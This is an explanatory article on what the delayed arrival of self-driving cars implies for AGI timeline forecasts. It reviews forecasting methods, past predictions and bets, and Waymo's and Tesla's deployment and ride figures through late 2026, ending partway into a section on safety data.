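# What the slow arrival of self-driving cars says about AI timelines

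## Why are self-driving cars used to judge AI timelines?

A self-driving car is one that software steers, accelerates and brakes. In the mid-2010s, some of the people building these cars expected them within a few years. *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) recounts that Elon Musk promised "complete autonomy" for Tesla's cars by 2017, and that Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, hoped driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reached its fourteenth city in September 2026. It still served only designated areas within those cities.

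An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. AGI has never been built, so forecasters look at similar cases. Driving is an obvious one because most adults can do it, the deadlines for automating it were public, and anyone can check the result. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, a talk she gave while at the research group AI Impacts, Bergal set out the usual argument. Self-driving cars took much longer than people expected, so perhaps many human tasks are very hard to automate. Revenue from automating them would then come late, and the investors who pay for AI progress might leave before AGI exists.

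### Forecasting from past cases

Arguments of this kind take the outside view, which means they forecast from how similar past cases turned out, not from the details of the present case. The past cases that a forecaster picks as similar enough are called the reference class, and picking them is the hard part. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the example of a film director, whose new film could be compared with his earlier ones or with other films of the same genre. Kahneman thought there was no single right choice, and he advised trying several classes and thinking more if they disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, saying that people now use the phrase for so many kinds of reasoning that he would rather they dropped it and named the method they are using.

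Tom Davidson applied the method to AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into it and that it had not produced AGI. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without success. From 1956 to 2020, *n* is 64, so the chance for the next year is 1/66. Applying the rule to each of the next sixteen years gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

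Davidson rejects this figure because at *n* = 0 the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research. In effect, he replaces the 2 with a larger number *X*, where 1/*X* is the chance one would have given AGI of arriving in that first year. He prefers values of *X* between 100 and 1,000. At *X* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 4%. His overall estimate, which also counts researchers and computing power, was about 8%.

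Counting failures requires a start date. Davidson calls this date the regime start-time and defines it as a time before which failure provides very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. A regime is a period whose methods and rate of progress differ so much from those of earlier periods that the earlier record is a poor guide.

A history of AI that starts in 1956 includes two waves of disappointed hope. Muehlhauser (2016), also writing for Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level machines might be only a couple of decades away. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The second wave, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser had heard the argument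 that this history should make us discount today's forecasts too, but he found the history more mixed than the usual account. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% put human-level machines more than fifty years away, and Marvin Minsky denied making the most notorious prediction of that early period, which a *Life* magazine reporter had attributed to him.

The usual reply is that those slumps happened under different conditions, before deep learning began to take over much of the field in about 2012. In deep learning, a network with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from examples, whereas older programs mostly followed rules that people had written. It could also use far more data and computing power than earlier methods. According to Bergal, the computing power that a dollar bought had grown about 1.4-fold a year for a long time, but only about 1.1-fold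 a year from around 2008. Then researchers moved their training to graphics chips, companies became willing to spend much more, and the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2018.

A forecast can change enormously depending on the period it extrapolates from. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers with at least twenty years in their subfields how far the field had moved toward human-level AI in that time. They answered 5 to 10% of the way, which Bergal estimates would put human-level AI 300 to 400 years away. A later survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which also included people newer to the field, implied about 36 years. Bergal thinks the two results are compatible because the twenty years included a long period of little progress, while extrapolating from the most recent five brings human-level AI "pretty soon".

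A new regime matters much less in Davidson's calculation. With *X* = 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%, and the same formula gives about 13% for a start in 2012. The regime argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of progress since 2012, because discarding the old failures removes a reason for pessimism without adding a reason for optimism.

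### A disappointment inside the new regime

Self-driving cars were years late even though their makers had deep learning. Believers in short AI timelines therefore can't entirely dismiss the delay as the failure of a different technology, as they can with the expert systems of the 1980s. Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018) describes how, as deep learning began to take off, the company's engineers worked with Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and cut the error rate in detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months. Musk's promises, from 2015 on, also fall well inside the deep learning period.

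Self-driving cars are only one case, however, and they fit more than one reference class. As products of deep learning, their slow arrival suggests that other such products could be slow too. But they are also heavy machines that move at speed around strangers, so they may have more in common with aircraft than with software that writes text or code, which would make the long wait less surprising. Their relevance also depends on how much of a driving system was deep learning in the first place, and judging that requires knowing the system's parts.

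### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to list the objects around the car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

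Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van from behind. The perception module has to detect both, the prediction module has to allow for the chance that the cyclist may swing out around the van, and the planning module has to slow the car or leave room. An error in one module affects the modules after it, so if the perception module misses the cyclist, even a perfect planner will steer the car as though the lane were free.

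Self-driving cars first used neural networks mainly for perception. In 2018 Waymo still called perception the most mature area for deep learning, although by then it also used networks in prediction, planning, mapping and simulation. Engineers across the industry wrote much of the remaining logic by hand. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that this went badly in cities because the number of possible situations has no practical limit, and a team can spend years adding rules for rare ones that human drivers handle intuitively.

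The alternative is an end-to-end system, one trained network that maps sensor data to driving decisions. The chipmaker Nvidia showed in 2016 that a network could steer from camera images, but only in fairly simple highway driving. Tesla switched to an end-to-end system in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of handwritten code with a single network. Waymo has moved part of the way. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a shift from many specialised modules to a few large models, plus an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people greatly exaggerate the contrast between modern AI at Tesla and handwritten rules at Waymo.

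The cars that missed the 2020 dates therefore mostly combined older and newer methods, so the older methods could be partly to blame for the delay. But in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that putting cars on the road safely and at scale takes more than better AI. He has an interest in this claim, because Waymo's long head start is worth more if he is right.

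### Assistance and driverless operation

Much confusion about progress comes from the word "self-driving", which people apply both to cars that need a watchful driver and to cars that need none. The engineering body SAE International separates them in SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels. In plain words, close to those that the American road-safety regulator NHTSA uses, they are:

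| Level | SAE's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person drives. The software at most warns, or steps in briefly in an emergency. |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The software either steers or controls speed. The person does the rest and watches the road. |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The software steers and controls speed. The person watches all the time, ready to take over. |
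| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The software drives. The person must take over on request. |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The software drives within a limited area. Everyone in the car is a passenger. |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The software drives on all roads and in all conditions. |

In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers Levels 1 and 2, where the software steers and brakes while a person must watch and be ready to take over. A driverless car operates on public roads with nobody in it responsible for driving. A robotaxi is a driverless car used as a taxi, and today's robotaxis are Level 4.

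The SAE levels depend on the role the designers gave the person, not on how well the car performs. A Level 2 car that crosses a city without anyone touching the wheel is still a Level 2 car, because its maker relied on somebody to catch the mistakes. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide to the SAE standard, says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. A smooth supervised trip is therefore weak evidence about the same trip with an empty driver's seat. Waymo calls the idea of improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy a "false summit", partly because human supervisors may smooth over odd situations without noticing. Waymo competes with Tesla, which is betting on roughly that route, but the point about supervisors can be judged separately from that rivalry.

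Even Level 4 leaves a lot unspecified, above all where the car may go. The service area, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the streets, weather and hours in which a driverless car is allowed to operate. In October 2026 Waymo extended its Los Angeles area down the coast as far as Torrance (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The cars could presumably have driven perfectly well in Torrance the week before, but residents could not ride in them there. When someone says that driverless cars have "arrived" in a city, they may be available in only part of it.

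During testing, companies use the distance between disengagements, when a human takes over from the driving software or the software hands over control, as a rough measure of progress. Brooks mentions that in 2019 Uber was aiming for one intervention every 13 miles and was far from reaching that. He invites readers to imagine their own cars breaking down that often.

Remote assistance is help that staff elsewhere give to a driverless car. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) lists typical tasks, such as identifying an object, approving a manoeuvre that the software has proposed, or interpreting another road user's hand signals. The software still does the driving, whereas in remote driving a distant person works the steering and brakes. A car that gets remote assistance therefore still counts as driverless,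 though it is not quite independent of people.

### From cars to general AI

Those who cite the cars in arguments about AGI rely on three separate inferences, which can stand or fall independently.

One argument concerns the gap between demonstrations and products. Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, lost a string of bets that self-driving ride services would be open in ten American cities by July 2023. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than an outsider would guess from performance on academic benchmarks, and he expects the same throughout machine learning. If so, an impressive demonstration of any AI system is weaker evidence that a usable product is near than it appears. He does not say how much weaker, and he recommends wide uncertainty about how long the gap takes to close.

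Another inference is from early gains in reliability to later ones. Engineers measure reliability in nines, where each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 99% to 99.9% success. Someone who takes ten rides has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at 99% and a 99% chance at 99.9%, so the two systems will usually look the same to them. The early gains leave the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. When a reader offered Brooks a motorway ride in a Tesla to show how far things had come, he answered that average performance does not include the edge cases, which were delaying deployment. Christiano thinks people apply this lesson too broadly. He argues that driving is a long run of snap judgments that nobody can check first, whereas a software engineer can write tests and reconsider.

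Brooks, a roboticist, reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence (AGI) should be able to drive, so AGI must be at least as hard to build as a self-driving car. By 2019 Urmson was saying that driverless cars would join the traffic slowly, over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off. Both steps can be disputed. As one of Brooks's readers pointed out, Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, so his figure seems to describe how long the cars would take to spread. And the lower bound holds only if AGI has to include driving. If AGI is defined by intellectual work alone, a system could qualify without being able to drive. Christiano also doubts that driving is the easier problem. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, so a skill that feels effortless to us may be very hard to build,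 an observation known as Moravec's paradox. He suggests that driving could easily be as hard to automate as the work of an engineer or a scientist, or harder, in which case the slow arrival of self-driving cars wouldn't show that AGI must come later.

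## What was predicted in the mid-2010s, and how confidently?

Most of the dates remembered by people who cite self-driving cars in arguments about AGI came from executives who had cars, shares or rides to sell, though these arguments often start from the claim that everyone expected the cars too soon. Executives may announce a date to hurry their engineers or reassure investors, and they seldom say how likely it is. A few people outside the companies wrote down a probability, a deadline and a test for whether the prediction had come true, so their forecasts can be scored properly.

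### Company targets and headlines

The twelve statements below date from 2013 to 2019. The third column includes the service area if the speaker named one.

| Made | Who | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | Missed |
| Sept 2013 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Cars that drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| 2014 | Daimler's chairman | Fully autonomous vehicles "could be ready" | 2025 | Missed |
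| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Driverless cars so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Musk | "Complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service, within limited areas | 2021 | Missed |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars, across the US | 2021 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | Musk | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
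| Nov 2017 | GM | Robotaxis at scale in dense American cities | 2019 | Missed |
| 2018 | Urmson, Aurora | Tens of thousands of vehicles | 2020 or 2021 | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis, wherever regulators allow | 2020 | Missed (there were none) |
| Apr 2019 | Urmson | Small-scale deployments | 2024 | Met |

Only the last and most modest of these came true. Some of the others were less firm than they look. Daimler's chairman spoke of when the vehicles could be ready, not when people would be riding in them. Urmson, who by 2018 was running a start-up called Aurora, gave 2020 or 2021 as the dates his partners would like, and said Aurora was moving as quickly as it could to support them. Daimler backed away from its prediction well before the date. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) quotes a November 2019 news report in which the company's chief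 executive announced a "reality check", because making the vehicles safe had proved harder than Daimler first thought.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who used the slow arrival of self-driving cars to argue that AGI will come late, has tracked a longer list of industry forecasts, which he copied from a web page in March 2017. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, found that twelve of the twenty-one forecasts had passed their dates unfulfilled. Five years later his list had twenty entries, eighteen of them due, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that none had come true. He does not count a car as self-driving if it can call on remote staff for help, but most of the forecasts would have failed even under a more lenient standard.

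Some of these statements are hard to score because they didn't specify a service area. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, so a 2015 prediction that the public would be able to hail a driverless car somewhere in America by 2020 would have been right. Urmson was badly wrong about the same year because he was hoping for cars that would be common wherever his son wanted to go. People who say the 2020 forecasts failed are mostly talking about forecasts of widespread availability, like Urmson's.

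Headlines were usually vaguer than the executives' own claims. Mind Matters' *Expert*, a commentary from around the start of 2020, recalls that *Wired* had announced 2016 as the year the self-driving car took the wheel. It is hard to know what would have made that true or false. The sceptics' headlines were no better. The commentary's own headline ruled out self-driving cars for a decade, but Waymo opened the Chandler service later in 2020.

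### Musk's dates

Musk began with a fairly cautious forecast. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 people would be able to get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. A year later he expected full autonomy in about three years. In December 2015 he expected it in about two, which put the date around 2017, six years earlier than his first forecast.

After that, Musk kept pushing the date back. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and put complete autonomy less than two years away. In November 2018 he expected it the following year. In February 2019 he said he was certain that within the year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a car park and drive the whole trip without an intervention. He made similar end-of-year promises in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. By the beginning of 2023 he had missed a deadline in each of the six years from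 2017 to 2022. Someone who knew nothing about cars could have applied Laplace's rule to those six failures and estimated a one in eight chance that he would meet the next deadline, which he also missed.

Musk understood the difficulty better than his predicted dates suggest. In May 2017, while predicting that drivers could sleep at the wheel in about two years, he said that a system that works 99.9% of the time is nowhere near good enough for that. He later sounded a little less certain, and in July 2023 he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

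Tesla investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Elon Musk had misled them about the timetable for self-driving cars. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. If that reading is right, the statements are poor evidence of what well-informed people believed at the time, even though they are often cited in arguments about AI timelines.

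Musk has done better with narrow, short-term promises. In January 2025 he said Tesla would start paid robotaxi rides in Austin in June, and it did. However, he had promised unsupervised cars, and these carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. That June he predicted a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the end of the month, and one did. His broader forecasts have continued to slip. In January 2026 he expected fully autonomous Teslas in dozens of major cities by the end of the year. In November Tesla had driverless robotaxis in eight cities, all in Texas and Florida.

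### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Christiano first offered to bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets, which he lost. These bets are much more useful for judging a forecaster than predictions that lack a stated probability and a clear test.

In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%, which gave him an expected gain of only $20 on a $100 stake. His estimate was 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He had spent ten to twenty hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. He argued largely from the general principle that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's limitations will last.

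In July 2023, he thought Phoenix might have met the terms since 2022, making it the first city to do so, and that San Francisco was close. Looking back, he believed that with more experience he would have said 30 to 40% on the same evidence. He reasoned that ten cities is a lot, that things tend to take longer than expected, and that people in a field may know about obstacles they can't easily explain. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

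One way to test that opinion is the Brier score. It takes the probability that a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so that lower scores are better. Ten cities did not have the service by July 2023, so the scores are:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

The forecaster at 10% wins easily. But someone who had declared the thing impossible would have scored a perfect zero, which suggests that one event is a bad basis for ranking people. It makes more sense to ask how each forecast would score on average if the same seven years could somehow run many times. Suppose the true chance was *p*. A forecast of *f* then has an expected score of

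*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is the same for everybody, so forecasters' penalties differ only by the square of their forecast's distance from *p*. If *p* was 35%, the middle of Christiano's revised range, then 60% and 10% were both 25 points away, and each added 0.0625 to the forecaster's penalty. His remark is exactly right by this measure if one accepts his 35%. If the true chance was only 15%, the added penalty for saying 60% was 81 times that for saying 10%.

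The failure of self-driving cars to arrive on time is a modest reason to trust the doubters more. It had a 90% chance of happening if the true probability of on-time arrival was 10%, and a 40% chance if that probability was 60%, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of 2.25. The number of bets doesn't strengthen this evidence, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

### When the tenth city opened

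Christiano made a new forecast in July 2023, in reply to a reader. His median estimate was that in about two and a half years, or by January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. He had first written two years, but changed it within a minute of posting and cited the change as a sign of how unstable the number was. He also said he would accept even odds on July 2028.

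Waymo reached ten cities on 24 February 2026, according to Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). It opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando that day. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the six it already served as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Orlando is not among the fifty largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service had included it since November 2025. Counting San Jose instead of Orlando still gives ten, about a month after Christiano's median.

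It is more doubtful that a member of the public could hail a car in all ten cities that day. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) explains that the company was at first inviting selected riders from the tens of thousands in the four new cities who had downloaded its app. A stricter test would require ten cities where anyone could ride. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announces that Nashville opened to everyone on 25 June. Dallas did so on 4 August, Houston on 20 August, and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. Together with the five cities Waymo had served since 2025 or earlier, that makes eleven, even without Miami and Orlando, so Waymo had met the stricter test by mid-October 2026.

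Some of the original bets set a harder condition by requiring that the cars be usable for more than half of a city's commutes, allowing for weather and the boundaries of the service area. Christiano's median for meeting that condition was about January 2027, a year later than for the easier one. That date may well slip, since Waymo still covers only part of most of these cities.

In April 2016, Christiano thought it slightly more likely than not that self-driving cars would reach ten cities in a little over seven years. By the easier reading of his prediction, they took just under ten, about a third longer. Musk's error was much larger. In December 2015 he predicted complete autonomy within two years, and Tesla had not delivered it a decade later.

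### The sceptics' record

Even Urmson, the sceptic whose "30 to 50 years" Brooks relied on in 2019, was too optimistic about the near term. Nobody can check that figure before 2049, and the small deployments he expected within five years did arrive. However, in another interview from around that time, which a reader of Brooks quoted, Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years. Waymo, by far the largest American operator, had only about 1,500 in May 2025.

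Brooks had published forecasts of his own a year earlier. Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, began from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstrations. He attached a date to each prediction in one of three forms: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He then promised to mark himself every 1 January for 32 years. These are his main predictions about driverless cars:

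| Prediction | No earlier than | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | Right, if Chandler was not a major city |
| Such services in ten major US cities, over larger areas, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Right |
| The same in fifty of the hundred biggest US cities | 2028 | Very probably right |
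| A motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right, but no such lane exists |
| A taxi service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Too pessimistic by about eight years, unless remote assistance disqualifies it |

The first date is uncertain because Brooks's scorecards of 2020 and 2021 give 2022, while those of 2026 give 2021. If the Chandler service counts, it came too early for his prediction to hold, whichever date is right. He refused to count it for two reasons. Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country, which seems a fair objection to calling it major. Waymo also had remote overseers and would not confirm that each was responsible for more than one car.

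That second reason matters most for his least accurate prediction. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had not expected before 2032, but he would not call it the same because people were still helping the cars remotely. As a regular passenger, he had also noticed that Waymo chose his pick-up point and rarely dropped him right at his house. The drop-off complaint is directly relevant, because his prediction was about arbitrary stops. The complaint about remote staff is weaker, because the cars still do their own driving and his original wording had no condition about remote help. He was wrong about this prediction, or at least much more wrong than he admits.

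In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) later relaxed the rule and agreed to count Waymo's kind of service towards the fifty-city prediction. He still declared himself right eighteen months early, because he could not see Waymo going from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Compton reported that Waymo had reached fourteen in September 2026, so Brooks's prediction will almost certainly prove right.

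Nearly all of these predictions say "no earlier than", which is a weakness because such a forecast is wrong only if the event comes early. It can't show that the forecaster was too optimistic, and it counts as correct even if the event never happens. In 2021, for example, Brooks marked his forecast about reserved motorway lanes technically correct, but admitted that he had thought such lanes were the way to get driverless cars safely onto motorways and that no one seemed to be working on them. His forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027 also looks safe, but their share in 2025 was far lower, at under 8.5%. Because he gave no probabilities, his forecasts can't be given a Brier score or compared directly with Christiano's.

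Brooks's exact predictions were sometimes very accurate. When Musk promised a million robotaxis, Brooks correctly predicted that no Tesla taxis would be operating without a safety driver on 31 December 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat any that existed, and Brooks agreed to join him.

One of Brooks's later scorecards, covering self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, had fourteen predictions right, one too pessimistic and one too optimistic. He has generally become more pessimistic. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes his view that progress would be even slower than he had thought in 2018, and that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability". In January 2026 he wrote that the success of self-driving cars in America would depend only on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Less than a year later,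 Tesla has driverless cars in eight cities, which makes that judgement look doubtful, although his prediction runs until 2036.

### Was everyone too optimistic?

Christiano remembers people in 2016 being skeptical about self-driving cars, which is almost the reverse of the usual story. Nearly everyone he spoke to thought a 50% chance of having them in ten cities was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on them thought his position was crazy. The only evidence of wild optimism he could find was high company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. He points out that a high valuation doesn't require much confidence. A 10% chance of becoming worth $200 billion can justify a price of $20 billion.

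Ford, GM, Nissan and Lyft all promised self-driving cars by specific dates. Urmson was running the most advanced project in the world when he said he hoped for self-driving cars by 2020. Brooks recalls that people in 2018 accused him of pessimism for predictions that have mostly turned out to be right or too optimistic.

The people Christiano remembers best also probably include doubters, because anyone who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. His question was also harder than the companies' targets, because reaching ten cities by 2023 required a successful launch followed by several years of quick expansion. An engineer might have believed GM's 2019 date for a first service and still turned down Christiano's odds.

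Even so, about a dozen people accepted an even bet against ten cities, and presumably few of them thought they were more likely to lose than to win. That is better evidence than anyone's memory of the mood, but it doesn't show how doubtful they were, since the bet would have appealed both to someone who gave ten cities a 45% chance and to someone who gave them 5%. A remark in CNN's review of the decade, quoted by Mind Matters, is also consistent with doubt. Matthew Johnson-Roberson, who had co-founded a company that made delivery robots, said that robotaxis had been "three years away for probably the last five years". He contrasted this hype with the problems that technologists understood would take ten, fifteen or twenty years.

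So "everyone" is wrong, and this affects how self-driving cars should count as a reference class for AGI. The companies' record is a good reason to discount a date announced by an AI company's chief executive. It is a much weaker reason to discount the private estimates of people who build the systems, because the few engineers whose opinions Christiano reports agreed with the side that won his bets.

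## How late did driverless cars come, and how complete is the service now?

The doubters won their bets about dates, but driverless taxis did start on a small scale after 2018, roughly when people had hoped. Most of the companies developing them then gave up, and the survivors have expanded quickly since 2024.

### Setbacks, 2018 to 2021

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and the safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber did not resume testing in self-driving mode on public roads until December.

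In 2017 Waymo began running a few cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Yet when it launched a paid service there in December 2018, it put safety drivers back behind the wheel and admitted only a few hundred customers. In July 2019 Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, postponed the launch it had planned for that year. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Chandler in October 2020, when it had about 600 vehicles. For most of the next two years, the public service stayed in the Phoenix suburbs.

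Uber gave up at about that time and handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, Urmson's start-up, in a deal that closed in January 2021. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota later that year.

### Contraction, 2022 to 2024

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, shut down in October 2022. Cruise seemed to be doing much better. Investors had valued it at $30 billion, and by 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Texas and Arizona. That August, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

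On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company took its driverless cars off the road everywhere. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Apple had cancelled its car project earlier that year.

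Most of the figures below come from Waymo, which outlasted most of its American rivals. They reflect the best programme's results, and the average across all programmes would be far worse.

### Expansion since 2024

Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and in 2026 it grew from six metropolitan areas to about fifteen. The exact number depends on how one counts. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives thirteen for 1 September, fourteen in a table, and fifteen if San Jose counts separately. Compton gave fourteen for the same week. By late October the number was fifteen, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo had said in February that it would expand into more than twenty additional cities during the year. It will fall well short of that unless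 it counts places where it is only testing.

The number of driverless cars varies widely among the cities served. Herger's table lists more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, and only a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The total was at least 3,800, compared with about 2,000 in August 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives a total of 4,488 in November, citing recall filings.

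Tesla's driverless service is newer. The company began removing safety monitors from some of its Austin cars in January 2026. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists the eight cities where the service now runs: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a supervising driver in each car. It has more than 1,300 vehicles in all, many of them Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals.

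On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether this included supervised rides or testing. It probably did, because the unsupervised total in October was only about 3.3 million miles. To reach 10 million without supervision, the cars would have had to drive twice as far in six weeks as in the previous nine months. Amazon's Zoox is smaller still and did not begin charging for rides in Las Vegas until August 2026.

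In China, the internet company Baidu started charging for rides with nobody in the driver's seat in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, when Waymo's public service was still confined to the Phoenix area. In October 2025 Baidu's service, Apollo Go, gave 250,000 driverless rides in its best week, a level that Waymo had reported six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in large Chinese cities. So by late 2025 at least two companies, with separate engineers and very different streets, had reached roughly that scale, which makes it harder to dismiss Waymo's success as a fluke.

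The Chinese government had hoped that carmakers would be mass-producing self-driving private cars by the end of 2025. That December it approved only two of the nine plans carmakers had submitted, and it limited those cars to a few stretches of motorway, where the software is not allowed to change lanes.

### A million rides a week

In late 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on track for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its weekly rides had doubled from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 by late March 2026, which is growth of about 6.5% a month. At that rate, it would reach a million in early 2027, a couple of months after the target.

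The official figure then stopped rising. In November 2026 a spokesperson was still saying more than half a million (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). FutureSearch notes that Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, gave no weekly number in its last two earnings calls. It guesses that the true figure is between 550,000 and 700,000 and thinks a million by the end of the year is very unlikely. FutureSearch's forecasts seem machine-written, so they deserve some caution, but Californian data support this one.

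Operators in California have to file their ride counts with a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a monthly record for Waymo in the state. That is about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second, because July and August were weak. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and did not start again until the end of July.

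In April, California accounted for about 330,000 of Waymo's roughly 500,000 weekly rides, leaving about 170,000 in other states. If California is at its September level, those states would have to supply about 643,000, nearly four times as many as in April, for Waymo to reach its target of a million. Waymo has fewer than a hundred cars in most of its new cities. It will almost certainly miss the target, probably by several hundred thousand rides a week.

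### Safety

The latest independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from July 2026, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Operators must report nearly every incident to the federal government, including minor scrapes, whereas the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Sixty-four of those involved a Waymo with no driver, over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

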